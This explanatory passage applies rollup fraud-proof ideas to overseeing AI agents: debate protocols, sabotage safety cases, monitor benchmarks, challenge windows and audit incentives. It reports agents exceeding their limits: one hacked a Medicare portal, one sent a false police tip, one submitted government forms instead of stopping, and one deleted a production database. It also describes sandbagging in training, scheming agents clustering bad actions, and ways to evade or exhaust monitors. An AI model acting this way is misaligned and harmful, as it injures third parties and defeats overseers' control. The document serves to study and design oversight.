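Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. In this protocol, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then selects a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and commits to saying it is either too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The two models repeat this process on the selected subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate.

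Suppose the prover hides one false claim among five but doesn't know which it is. The estimator gives each claim an 80% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover selects is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. After another such round, the error is about 4 points. The prover gains very little, and the estimator wins if neither side can find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win only if a model of its kind can answer every subclaim in its argument. However, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims a round, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular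 one.

The most restrictive condition is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the claim requires errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. A claim that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because a single error can overturn it.

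Claims of good conduct usually have this fragile form. "All 1,024 records followed the rules" is true only if every record did. If the debaters halve the batch each round, ρ is 2, and the effect compounds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 over ten rounds. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in the same way, so the method would save nothing over opening records at random. An accusation such as "These three changes leak passwords" is less fragile because it depends on only three links, however many records the batch contains. It would therefore make sense for the challenger to act as the prover and name the breach. This is an inference from the definitions, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments.

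When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is true when the prover is a model requesting permission to act. When the prover is a challenger, however, the same rule causes some true accusations to fail. The protocol also rejects long honest arguments along with obfuscated ones, because it doesn't distinguish between them. The theory is not yet settled. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability.

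Even when a verdict is correct, the winner has some freedom to influence the judge on other matters. In the mathematical model of Holland and colleagues, a debater shifts its stated probabilities by too little to lose, and the pattern of shifts carries information about an unrelated yes-or-no question. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a challenger that wins every dispute honestly could choose which true facts a referee sees and so shape the referee's opinion of other agents. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent bias across rounds, which limits this freedom but does not remove it.

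### How many errors a deployment can absorb

Buhl and colleagues set out what debate would have to achieve before a company could rely on it. They sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) for a research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the research.

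The argument has four claims. First, the model has learned to play the debate game well. Second, playing well makes it honest in all but a small fraction of cases. Third, continued training keeps that fraction small during deployment. Fourth, the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors, because serious sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and the agent can't take that many in one session.

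The chance of sabotage depends heavily on Z, the number of bad actions it requires. In a session of 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is one. If errors are independent and sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance is roughly one in nine million. If it takes only one, as deleting a production database does, the chance is 63%.

It is generous to assume that bad actions occur independently when an agent might be scheming. An agent that averages one bad action a session could take none in nine sessions out of ten and ten in the other. Limiting the average to one therefore guarantees only that the chance of ten or more bad actions in a session is at most 10%. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and they reset the datacentre so that errors can't build up between sessions, but their argument would still need a limit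 on how errors cluster within a session.

They acknowledge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". One gap is that nobody knows how to show that a model isn't holding back its best strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. They also say that other methods may be needed for errors that cause harm only in combination, as the three code changes do.

### Voting on fragments

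When no proof is possible, an overseer can ask several reviewers to vote. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for auditing the reasoning that models write before they answer. Software divides the reasoning into fragments, from the overall goal down to single calculations. Programs check the calculations, language models judge steps of easy or medium difficulty, and people judge the hard ones. Each auditor publishes a hash of its vote before revealing it, so that auditors can't copy each other. The system weights each vote by the money the auditor has staked, and malicious auditors lose some of their stake.

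Huang and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy on tests that include mathematics, programming and general knowledge, 4 to 18% above the comparison methods. They also prove that the vote gives the right result when up to 30% of participants are adversarial. A fraud proof offers much stronger protection because it needs only one honest challenger, whereas an honest auditor loses the vote if the majority is dishonest.

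For the courier email, a vote may still be the best option. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A vote would do little for the code changes. To protect trade secrets, TRUST gives each auditor a fragment without the full context, so the auditor who sees Friday's grant of access would not see Monday's change to the log.

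### Directing reviewers to consequential decisions

Debates and votes both start after someone has picked out a decision to question. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied that earlier step in software projects. They tested eight language models as monitors, which had to find decisions that a user would want to verify and cite the evidence for them. The benchmark has three sets of 100 tasks:

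| Set | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Important behaviour in the code that an incomplete specification doesn't mention |
| SilentSwap | Five changes that contradict the specification although the software still passes its existing tests |
| FeedbackTrace | In a real session, the decision that the user later objected to, using only what came before the objection |

They compared monitors that read the raw material with monitors that read it through an "evidence-grounded behavior graph", which a fixed procedure builds without a language model. For a session log, the procedure groups each request with the agent's actions and replies, sorts the groups by task, and keeps links to the original text.

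The graph helped every model find evidence in SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace. On SilentSwap, the best model's score for finding the altered lines rose from 0.56 to 0.71 out of 1. On FeedbackTrace, the share of sessions in which a monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose from 34–55%, depending on the model, to 37–61%. The instructions also helped the monitors by telling them that every SilentSwap task contained exactly five changes and every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision to find.

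Sun and colleagues also traced the failures of three monitors that used the graph. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitors had the relevant evidence but misjudged it in about 70 to 80% of their failures. In FeedbackTrace, this was true of every failure. Better records would not have prevented these misjudgements. People don't fully agree on such cases either. Two human reviewers reached the same conclusion on 93 of the 100 FeedbackTrace sessions.

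In a separate test, three monitors classified cases by whether they contained anything worth raising. Sun and colleagues built each set from 50 cases that did and 50 that didn't. On real sessions, the model GLM-5.3 with the graph caught 54% of the cases worth raising and gave false alarms on 16% of the others. Without the graph, it caught 46% and gave false alarms on 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph caught 94% but gave false alarms on 84%.

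Real workloads probably contain far fewer decisions worth raising than this half-and-half mix. If 100 sessions in 10,000 contained one, a monitor with GLM-5.3's rates would raise 54 correct alerts and 1,584 false ones. A reviewer would open about 30 sessions for each real problem, compared with 100 when choosing at random. The monitor would still have to read all 10,000 sessions, averaging about 54,000 tokens each, and would miss 46 of the 100 problems.

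## Challenge windows and actions that cannot be undone

A challenger who finds a real violation also has to report it before the challenge window closes. If no challenge has succeeded by then, the result reaches finality, meaning it can no longer be reversed under the system's rules. On rollups, the window delays users' withdrawals of coins to the main ledger. Arbitrum's documentation gives a typical window of 6.4 days on its main rollup, Arbitrum One.

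The delay protects users because no money leaves the rollup until the challenge window closes. An agent's email or database command usually takes effect at once, so it may do harm before anyone can dispute it. A window's usefulness to an overseer depends on how quickly someone finds the problem and whether the action can wait.

### Why rollups wait about a week

Playing out a dispute takes much less than a week. The conventional challenge window is seven days mainly in case someone blocks the challenger's messages, according to *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post by L2BEAT, a group that tracks and rates rollups.

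Ethereum's validators, who propose and vote on its blocks, decide which transactions get in. If a majority of validators colluded, they could reject every block that contained a fraud proof. A thief working with them could submit a rollup batch that credits the thief with everyone's coins, then withdraw the coins once the challenge window closed. Coins in an ordinary Ethereum account are safer, since even a majority can't move them without the owner's signature.

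To stop such an attack, honest users would have to switch to a version of the ledger that excludes the censoring validators, a step called a fork. L2BEAT's rough timeline allows one day to notice the censorship, five days to agree on, write and activate the fork, and one day to submit the fraud proof and finish the dispute. A commenter on the post calls seven days somewhat arbitrary, since an earlier Ethereum fork took nearly a month to resolve.

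Attackers could also censor through many short delays. In a dispute with many rounds, each side has a clock that runs only during its own turn, as in chess. L2BEAT counts about 70 moves in Arbitrum's procedure, of which the honest side makes 35. An attacker who delayed each of those 35 moves by five hours would use up 175 hours of the honest side's clock, slightly more than a week, without blocking any message for a whole day.

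### The case for shorter windows

The challenge window ties up users' money. Firms called liquidity providers pay users immediately and wait out the window themselves for a fee. In June 2026 the rollup Base cut its standard window from seven days to five, citing lower fees and more reliable service.

The shortest safe challenge window depends on which attacks it must withstand. Suppose a colluding majority is too unlikely to plan for, but 99% of blocks still omit the challenger's message. The chance that n blocks in a row omit it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 916 blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so 916 blocks take about three hours. If the honest side has to make 35 moves and allows that long for each, it needs about four and a half days.

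An attacker can also pay validators to leave out a challenger's message. The attacker has to outbid the challenger's fee in every block of the window, so an attacker with a budget B fails if the challenger offers more than B/n, where n is the number of blocks. Against an attacker with $10 billion, L2BEAT's *Cont: Stage 1 challenge period reduction discussion* puts the necessary fee at about $33 million for a one-hour window, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week. The calculation assumes that one message is enough, because its arrival would extend the window to seven days.

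Critics of very short windows worry about delays from causes other than bribery, such as software faults and network attacks. One commenter on L2BEAT's discussion warns that an attacker could combine several methods, so analysing each alone underestimates the risk. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* sets a five-day minimum for rollups that still rely on a council with emergency powers, allowing one day for bribery and four for network failures. The four days are eight times a 12-hour limit based on the worst failures in Ethereum's history. Rollups that want L2BEAT's highest rating still need seven days.

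The wait already varies in practice. Arbitrum One's window had accidentally fallen below the old minimum because a setting assumed 13 seconds per Ethereum block, and blocks now take 12. L2BEAT's *Base Chain* confirms that Base waits five days when a batch comes with one kind of proof and one day when it comes with two, a signature from trusted hardware and a mathematical proof.

Some designs lengthen the challenge window when there are signs of a problem. *Reducing challenge times in rollups* proposes a program on the ledger that checks for signs of censorship, so that the wait can be short when there are none. SilentCicero, a pseudonymous author on an Ethereum research forum, objects that this would miss censorship that leaves no missing blocks, and proposes that challengers check in regularly instead. The batch soon becomes final if they all report no problem, but the window lengthens,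 up to seven days, if any of them fails to check in. A censor can block a check-in but can't forge one, so censorship only prolongs the wait. Hourly check-ins at $3 each would cost a challenger $26,280 a year on Ethereum.

An overseer inside one organisation can do the same with very little effort. It can give challengers a direct channel that the agents can't interfere with, so it doesn't need to allow six days for thousands of strangers to notice an attack and agree on a fork. If an agent or a careless engineer switches off a monitor, the missing check-in keeps recent actions provisional until someone finds out why. SilentCicero notes that a long window also leaves time to fix faults in the checking software, and this applies to agents too.

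### The shortest workable window

Even with nobody interfering, a window has to be long enough for an honest challenger to do its work:

window ≥ time to retrieve the data + time to detect the fault + time to build the proof + time to submit it

Ruan and Zhang use this sum for their AGNT2 ledger. They allow one to five minutes to retrieve a batch, less than a minute each to rerun it and build the proof, and less than five minutes to get the proof onto the main ledger. In the worst case, an honest challenger needs 8 to 12 minutes. They set the window at one hour, five to seven times as long, to allow for outages and restarts.

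This is a design calculation. Nobody has run the complete dispute process or measured how long an honest challenger takes under load. The five minutes for submission assume ordinary congestion, so the sum does not allow for delays caused by a well-funded censor. It also counts only one submission, but a batch of 250,000 operations would take 18 rounds of halving. If each round took five minutes, the dispute would last 90 minutes, so the rules would need to let a dispute continue after the window for opening one had closed.

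Separating those two periods also helps an overseer. A challenger may need only minutes to object to a payment, while a referee may need days to decide whether the agent had permission. The overseer can hold the payment as soon as someone objects and rule on it later, although false objections could delay honest work.

For agents, detection usually takes most of the time. A program can rerun AGNT2's transactions in less than a minute because it applies fixed rules, but judging an agent's conduct may require a person, who may be off work when the alert arrives. If a monitor raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. A one-hour window makes sense only for faults that software can recognise on its own, or for teams with a reviewer always on duty.

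### Backlogs and cascading reversals

A longer window leaves more work provisional. The backlog is the rate of actions multiplied by the length of the window:

| Window | Provisional actions at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 200 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 5 days | 120,000 |
| 7 days | 168,000 |

If 50 of those 1,000 actions are payments averaging $200, a seven-day hold keeps $1.68 million waiting at any time.

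Agents also build on each other's provisional work. Suppose one agent records a supplier's price as $12 instead of $120. A second uses that figure in a quote, and a third orders stock to fill the resulting sale. When a challenger gets the price entry cancelled, the overseer has to cancel the quote and the order too, because both depend on the false price. If each result feeds two further actions, ten generations of work produce 2,046 later actions that depend on the original mistake.

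Ruan and Zhang examined short traces from three common frameworks for building agents. In the AutoGen trace, each of the 23 interactions depended on the one before, so cancelling the first would cancel all 23, and an error at a random point would cancel 12 on average. The CrewAI and LangGraph traces had a few steps that could run independently. Three traces are too few to generalise from, but long chains of dependent steps are probably common wherever agents pass work to each other.

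Their design makes such chains easy to follow. Every reply includes the hash of the request it answers, and every combined task lists its parts, so a program can start from a cancelled action and find what depends on it. An agent's real dependencies are harder to list. It may have read the wrong price in a shared document an hour earlier, and nobody can be certain whether that affected its next decision. Listing everything the agent read would catch the dependency, but it would also mean cancelling much work that was fine.

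The overseer can keep cascades small by letting agents build freely on provisional work but not letting them send any of it outside the organisation. In the example, the agents could prepare the quote and the order immediately but send neither until the price entry was final.

### Which actions can wait

A challenge window prevents harm only if the action takes effect after the window closes. If it takes effect earlier, a successful challenge can at best limit the damage, and sometimes it only establishes who was at fault.

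| Agent action | What a challenge during the window achieves | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Staged file edit, kept in a separate copy | Prevents harm, because the overseer discards the copy | Rarely needed, unless the edit changes permissions or safeguards |
| Payment held in a queue | Prevents harm if someone objects before the money leaves | Needed for large or urgent payments |
| Sent message | Limits harm through a correction or apology | Needed for messages with legal, medical or public consequences |
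| Disclosed secret | Limits harm if the secret is a password, which the owner can change; otherwise only assigns blame | Needed whenever private data leaves the organisation |
| Physical effect | Limits harm if the process is still running; otherwise only assigns blame | Needed wherever the effect could injure someone or cause serious damage |

The same action can fall into different rows depending on how the organisation sets up its tools. A deletion is final if the storage system erases the data immediately, but works like a staged edit if the system hides the files for a week before erasing them. With that delay, the Replit agent's deletion of a production database would have been a brief outage. An email that waits in an outbox for ten minutes is a held message during that time, and a monitor can stop it.

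A company can queue a bank transfer for a day before releasing it. On a public ledger, however, as Alqithami stresses, nobody can undo a payment once it is final, and a manipulated agent could empty a wallet before a person had time to react, so any delay has to come before the agent signs the payment. Rollups can hold withdrawals because their rules build the wait into the payment system, but a seller who has already shipped goods has no such protection.

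The harm from disclosing private information depends on who has seen it. Once the courier has read about Ms Okafor's chemotherapy, no ruling can make the courier forget it. The challenge might still lead the company to change the agent's instructions, which would protect the next customer. Some physical effects also cannot be undone. An operator can stop a pump that an agent started by mistake, but cannot recover chemicals that a lab robot has already mixed.

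Approving actions in advance takes reviewers' time. If 2% of 1,000 hourly actions need approval and each takes two minutes, a reviewer spends 40 minutes of every hour on approvals while the agents wait. Software can make some of these decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a filter can act in time to prevent harm, but only when it recognises the problem.

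### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had the task of researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved some there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. The delays correspond roughly to the parts of the window calculation:

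| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

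A seven-day challenge window would have closed on 26 June, up to 47 days before OpenAI found the breach. At 1,000 actions an hour, a 54-day window would leave 1.3 million actions provisional. Even a window that long would not have prevented the intrusion, which was over in about an hour. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so the surviving records helped establish what had happened.

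A faster report could still have limited the harm, since the security hole stayed open to anyone else who found it. The known damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

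Detection was slow in other cases too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. These cases don't establish a typical delay, because incidents that a company stops within minutes seldom make the news. Still, an overseer can't assume that someone will notice serious misconduct within a week.

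On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

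A prompt retraction of the tip could have spared investigators from following it up, but preventing the tip from being sent required a check before submission. Anderson also reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop is therefore weak protection if the model can still submit the form. If the browser tool had held every outside form until a reviewer released it, neither the tip nor the forms in the second case would have reached a government website without approval.

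## Who raises challenges, and what it costs them

A challenge window achieves nothing if nobody checks the work while it is open. The honest-challenger assumption requires only one honest party, but that party must be watching when the batch appears, recognise the fault, have money for the bond and fees, get its messages to the referee, and have a reason to make the effort.

Anyone can detect a wrong result on a rollup by rerunning the transactions. It is harder to fund the checking and give people a reason to do it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *One Node, Two Roles* that the two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, now let anyone act as a challenger. Running the computer needed to check results costs about a dollar an hour. Posting or disputing a result on Arbitrum One also requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $9.8 million. At 5%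 interest, tying it up costs $56 an hour. As long as every posted result is correct, the checker typically earns nothing.

### When checking doesn't pay

Suppose checking a batch costs c, and catching a fraud earns a reward R. If a fraction f of batches is fraudulent, a check earns f × R on average, so checking pays only when

f > c / R

If a check costs $1 (c) and catching a fraud earns $500 (R), checking loses money when fewer than 0.2% of batches are fraudulent. At one fraudulent batch in 1,000, for example, checking all 1,000 costs $1,000 and earns $500. A checker who cares only about money stops, and fraud below the threshold goes unchecked. Loi Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. A forum post, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, sums up a later version by the computer scientist Edward Felten: a city that paid its police only for crimes solved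 would end up with no police.

The fraud rate isn't fixed, however, because a cheat can respond to how closely others are watching. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, model this as a game between an asserter, who posts a true or false claim, and a checker, who decides whether to check it. An undetected false claim earns the asserter U and costs the checker L. A detected one hands the asserter's bond, R, to the checker. Neither side can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the checker always checked, the asserter would never cheat, the checker would stop bothering, and cheating would pay again. The game balances only when each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent:

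fraud rate = c / (R + L)

checking rate = U / (R + U)

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, checking a claim costs $1, the asserter posts a $1 million bond, the checker loses $100,000 if a false claim goes through, and the asserter can steal $1 billion. The asserter then cheats about once in 1.1 million claims, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time. About one claim in 1.1 billion is a successful theft, so the average loss is 91 cents per claim.

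Raising the bond in this model makes the checker check less often, because an asserter with more to lose needs less watching. With 12 checkers, each checks only 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one checks stays at 99.9%. False claims become nearly four times as common, because the checkers have to share any reward. A system still needs spare checkers in case one goes offline. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to do better than the model, because some people will check claims to serve the public or protect their reputation.

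### Planted violations and proof of checking

If real faults are too rare to make checking worthwhile, the system's designer can plant some. In the $500 example, planting more than one fault in every 500 batches would make it profitable to check every batch. The designer would then pay at least $1 a batch in rewards on average, which covers the whole cost of checking. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), Truebit, an early system for outsourcing computation, posts invalid results on purpose for this reason.

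The designer can also require proof that checkers have done the work. In Mamageishvili and Felten's scheme, a validator (a rollup's term for a party that checks results) must sometimes post its own result, and it can find out when only by doing the whole computation. Arbitrum's "attention challenges" work this way and penalize validators that fail to respond. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests of individual validators. If a test comes up with probability p and missing it costs S, checking pays when p × S is greater than the cost of checking, c. A $500 penalty therefore has the same effect as a $500 reward, except that lazy checkers pay instead of the designer.

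Anchuri and colleagues point out that such payments may buy names instead of independent checks. One operator can do the computation once and submit proofs under many registered identities. If the total reward doesn't shrink as more identities register, an arrangement with one identity per operator is stable only when the number of operators, A, satisfies

A ≤ 1 + 2d / c

where d is the cost of an extra identity and c is the cost of running the computer. On Arbitrum One they put d at $0.91 an hour and c at $1.00, which allows two independent operators. Making each proof cover a record of the computation 16 times as long raises d enough for 29. Cutting the total reward when too many identities register can support 30 at the original cost, but 15 operators with two identities each would be just as stable. An overseer who hires several firms to review agents' records has a similar problem if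 the firms all buy their reviews from the same subcontractor.

### When a penalty deters

The same reasoning shows how often an overseer has to audit to make cheating unprofitable. Let G be the gain from an undetected violation and P the penalty for a detected one. The audit rate is q, and d now stands for the chance that a reviewer who reads the record recognises the violation. The cheat's expected gain is

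(1 − qd) × G − qd × P

which is negative when

qd > G / (G + P)

This formula is Mamageishvili and Felten's checking rate in different notation. Suppose an operator saves $1,000 by skipping a required approval, but loses that saving and forfeits another $9,000 if caught. To deter the operator, the chance of getting caught has to exceed 10%. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations, the audit rate therefore has to exceed 12.5%. If the operator keeps the $1,000 even when caught, the audit rate has to be almost 14%.

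Light auditing can't deter theft when the possible gain is much larger than the penalty. For the loss of a $1 million bond to deter a thief from taking $1 billion, the thief must expect to be caught more than 99.9% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the party has some idea of the odds, responds to its expected loss and can pay the penalty. It doesn't apply to honest mistakes or to a nearly bankrupt company, which has little left to lose.

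A bond deters cheating only if the cheat can't get it back. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a proposer that sees an honest challenge coming and uses its own second account to win the dispute first. If the winner receives a share α of the bond D, the cheat loses only (1 − α) × D. Most rollups award the winner nearly all of the bond. Arbitrum guarantees the winner just 1%, so a cheat who challenges itself still loses the other 99%. However, an honest challenger is also guaranteed only 1%.

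Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether a reward can both cover honest challengers' costs and guarantee that cheats lose a minimum fraction η of the bond. If only the first successful challenger gets paid and parties can bid for priority, no reward guarantees both. Sharing it equally among all successful challengers can work, provided the system destroys the rest of the bond and α satisfies

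N × c / D ≤ α ≤ (1 − η) / φ

N is the number of challengers, c is the most any of them spends, and φ is the fraction who collude with the cheat. Suppose there are 20 challengers who each spend up to $100, the bond is $10,000, and a quarter of the challengers collude. If cheats must lose at least 80% of the bond, the share of the bond paid out must be between 20% and 80%.

### Delay and exhaustion attacks

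If anyone can take part, one attacker can appear under hundreds of names, which is known as a Sybil attack. The attacker can use these false identities to delay a settlement or to exhaust the honest side's money, computing power or space on the ledger. Donno (2024) says in the abstract of a conference talk, *Fraud proofs war*, that exhaustion attacks make the single-honest-challenger assumption much more complicated than its inventors expected.

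*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay attack on Arbitrum's original dispute procedure. One of the attacker's accounts posts a false result while the others post the correct one. Each party can fight only one dispute at a time, so the account with the false result disputes the attacker's other accounts first, and each of them loses on purpose as slowly as possible. With N accounts, the attacker can cause a delay of about 2N challenge periods, or 20 weeks for ten accounts if a period lasts a week. Arbitrum therefore allowed only an approved list of parties to take part in disputes.

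The confederates could lose on purpose because each party committed only to the final state, so an account could post the right answer and then give false midpoints during the halving. Newer designs require a Merkle root covering the state after every step, or at regular intervals, and the referee rejects any midpoint that doesn't match it. A correct claim can then lose only if nobody responds in time, and any honest party can take over its defence without trusting whoever posted it. The honest side needs only one such claim, but must still defend it against every false one.

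Cartesi, a rival rollup project, answered with a knockout tournament called Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT). False claims eliminate each other, so the honest side fights one match at a time, and 1,000 false claims last only ten rounds. But the tournament can be slow, because each round can take a week or more. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims would take at least five weeks if the attacker also censored messages. Recording the state after every step takes a lot of computation, so Cartesi also described a version that starts with widely spaced states and adds detail in further tournaments. By their estimate, an attacker could prolong a three-level dispute to 27 weeks with fewer than 80 bonds.

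BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), Arbitrum's replacement for its original procedure, tests the correct claim against all the false ones at once. A dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. But the honest side has to answer every false claim, so its costs rise in proportion to the attacker's. BoLD also works in three levels, each with a separate bond.

Dave, Cartesi's successor to PRT, sorts the claims into small groups and repeats short rounds of matches. Each claim starts with 21 lives and loses one when it runs out of time. The clock for each match allows eight hours for censorship, so an attacker who can block messages for a total of one week can't use up all 21 lives. Dave matches claims with similar numbers of lives where possible, which limits how far an attacker can sacrifice weak claims to preserve strong ones.

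### Cheap entry or fast settlement

*Fraud Proofs Are Broken* (Coutinho, 2024) calculates how large BoLD's bonds must be to make an attacker spend ten times as much as the honest side. Coutinho, a Cartesi developer, assumes that computing and ledger fees cost the honest side $1,000 per dispute, so the smallest bond must be $10,000. Each higher level's bond must be ten times the one below it, or the attacker could pay one large bond and then flood a cheaper level. That makes the middle bond $100,000 and the top one $1 million. A hundredfold advantage would require a top bond of $1 billion. Even with the tenfold advantage, defenders would need $100 million at hand to stop an attacker willing to burn $1 billion.

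Alvarez and colleagues accept that an attacker can force the honest side to spend in proportion to the attacker's own spending. They argue that a tenfold advantage for the honest side is realistic, that honest parties can pool their money, and that the protocol reimburses them afterwards. They consider disputes lasting four to six months unworkable.

Arbitrum's bonds give a smaller advantage. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* lists them as 3,600, 555 and 79 ether, so each is about 6.5 to 7 times the next. This fits the claim in *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) that an attacker 6.5 times better funded than the defenders would win. *Dave* concludes that "one honest player" should mean an amount of honest resources rather than a person.

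A later post by Dave's developers, *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, compares the designs against an attacker who burns a million ether:

| Design | Bond to enter (ether) | Honest side's outlay (ether) | Delay | How a false claim could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 | 1,000,000 | 1 week | Attacker outspends the defenders |
| BoLD | 3,600 | 150,000 | 1 week | Attacker outspends them about 6.5 to 1 |
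| PRT, single level | 1 | 1 | 20 weeks | Attacker censors for longer than the rules allow for |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 3 weeks | Attacker censors for longer than the rules allow for |

At the price Anchuri and colleagues use, BoLD's defenders would have to raise about $410 million within days, and the attacker would lose $2.7 billion. Users with billions at stake might be able to raise the money, but nobody has tested whether they could do it in time.

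Dave's figures look somewhat better than its analysis supports. Nehab and colleagues say that disputes end within 2 to 5 challenge periods for any realistic number of false claims. A million ether would buy about 333,000 claims at 3 ether each. The post's delay estimates imply that an attack of that size would take about 34 days under the standard design, and 19 under a variant that Dave's developers had not fully studied. For about a million claims in groups of four, the paper gives 34 days, or 50 if the attacker also uses its full week of censorship. A month's delay is still much less serious than a theft, but Dave had no complete implementation when the developers answered readers' questions about these estimates.

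The gap between the designs may narrow. Dave requires a mathematical proof of the last disputed step, which lets that step cover far more computation and removes the need for several levels. Nehab and colleagues calculate that the same change would cut the honest side's spending in BoLD from at least 13.4% of the attacker's to 0.1%, although the bond would stay high and defenders would need a lot of computing power.

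### What runs now, and what it has caught

BlockEden (2026) reports that Optimism's fraud proofs went live on its main network on 10 June 2024 and had a difficult start. An audit by the security firm Spearbit (2024) found that an attacker with more money could counter an honest defender. The BoLD protocol has run on Arbitrum One and a sister network since February 2025 (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025).

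The rules and the market are not yet fully settled. According to *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, a council with emergency powers has two days after a BoLD dispute to step in if the program that judges the final step has a serious bug. *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) reports that four other projects, including MegaETH, have chosen to replace the whole exchange of moves with one mathematical proof of the fraud. Base runs software that recomputes the state at a series of checkpoints and disputes the first mismatch.

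A search up to early December 2026 found no published account of a live rollup's dispute process stopping a real theft. The search didn't cover the ledgers' own records, which may contain small or mistaken disputes. Even a complete absence of such cases would be weak evidence that the bonds deter theft, because the record would look the same if no thief had yet thought the attack worth trying.

It is also still uncertain whether anyone will be paid for routine checking. According to Delphi Digital's comparison, the Arbitrum Foundation would pay active honest parties a service fee when there were no disputes. But Anchuri and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe continuous checking as typically unpaid.

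### Keeping an agent monitor alert

A program that monitors agents doesn't need a reward, because it runs whenever the overseer schedules it. The people who fund and train it face the verifier's dilemma instead. A monitor that has found nothing for a year is easy to cut from a budget. Training can also produce a monitor that approves every record, since doing so is correct 99.8% of the time if only 0.2% of records contain violations.

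Planted violations help with both problems. The overseer can add invented records to the reviewers' copy of a batch, so no agent has to do anything harmful and the original log stays intact. If the overseer commits to a list of the planted records beforehand, it can later prove which ones were tests. If a monitor finds 40 of 50, its detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The estimate covers only violations like the planted ones, and a monitor that learns to recognise the tests may do worse on real cases.

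### False alarms and the price of a challenge

An exhaustion attack on an overseer would use up reviewers' time. At ten minutes per challenge, a reviewer can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so 480 false ones would take ten working days. A faulty monitor could cause this as easily as a hostile one. An overseer inside one organisation can issue challengers' identities itself and limit how many disputes each may have open. This rules out most Sybil attacks, as long as agents can't create challenger accounts. But a challenger that has reached its limit can't report a real violation, so urgent cases need a separate route.

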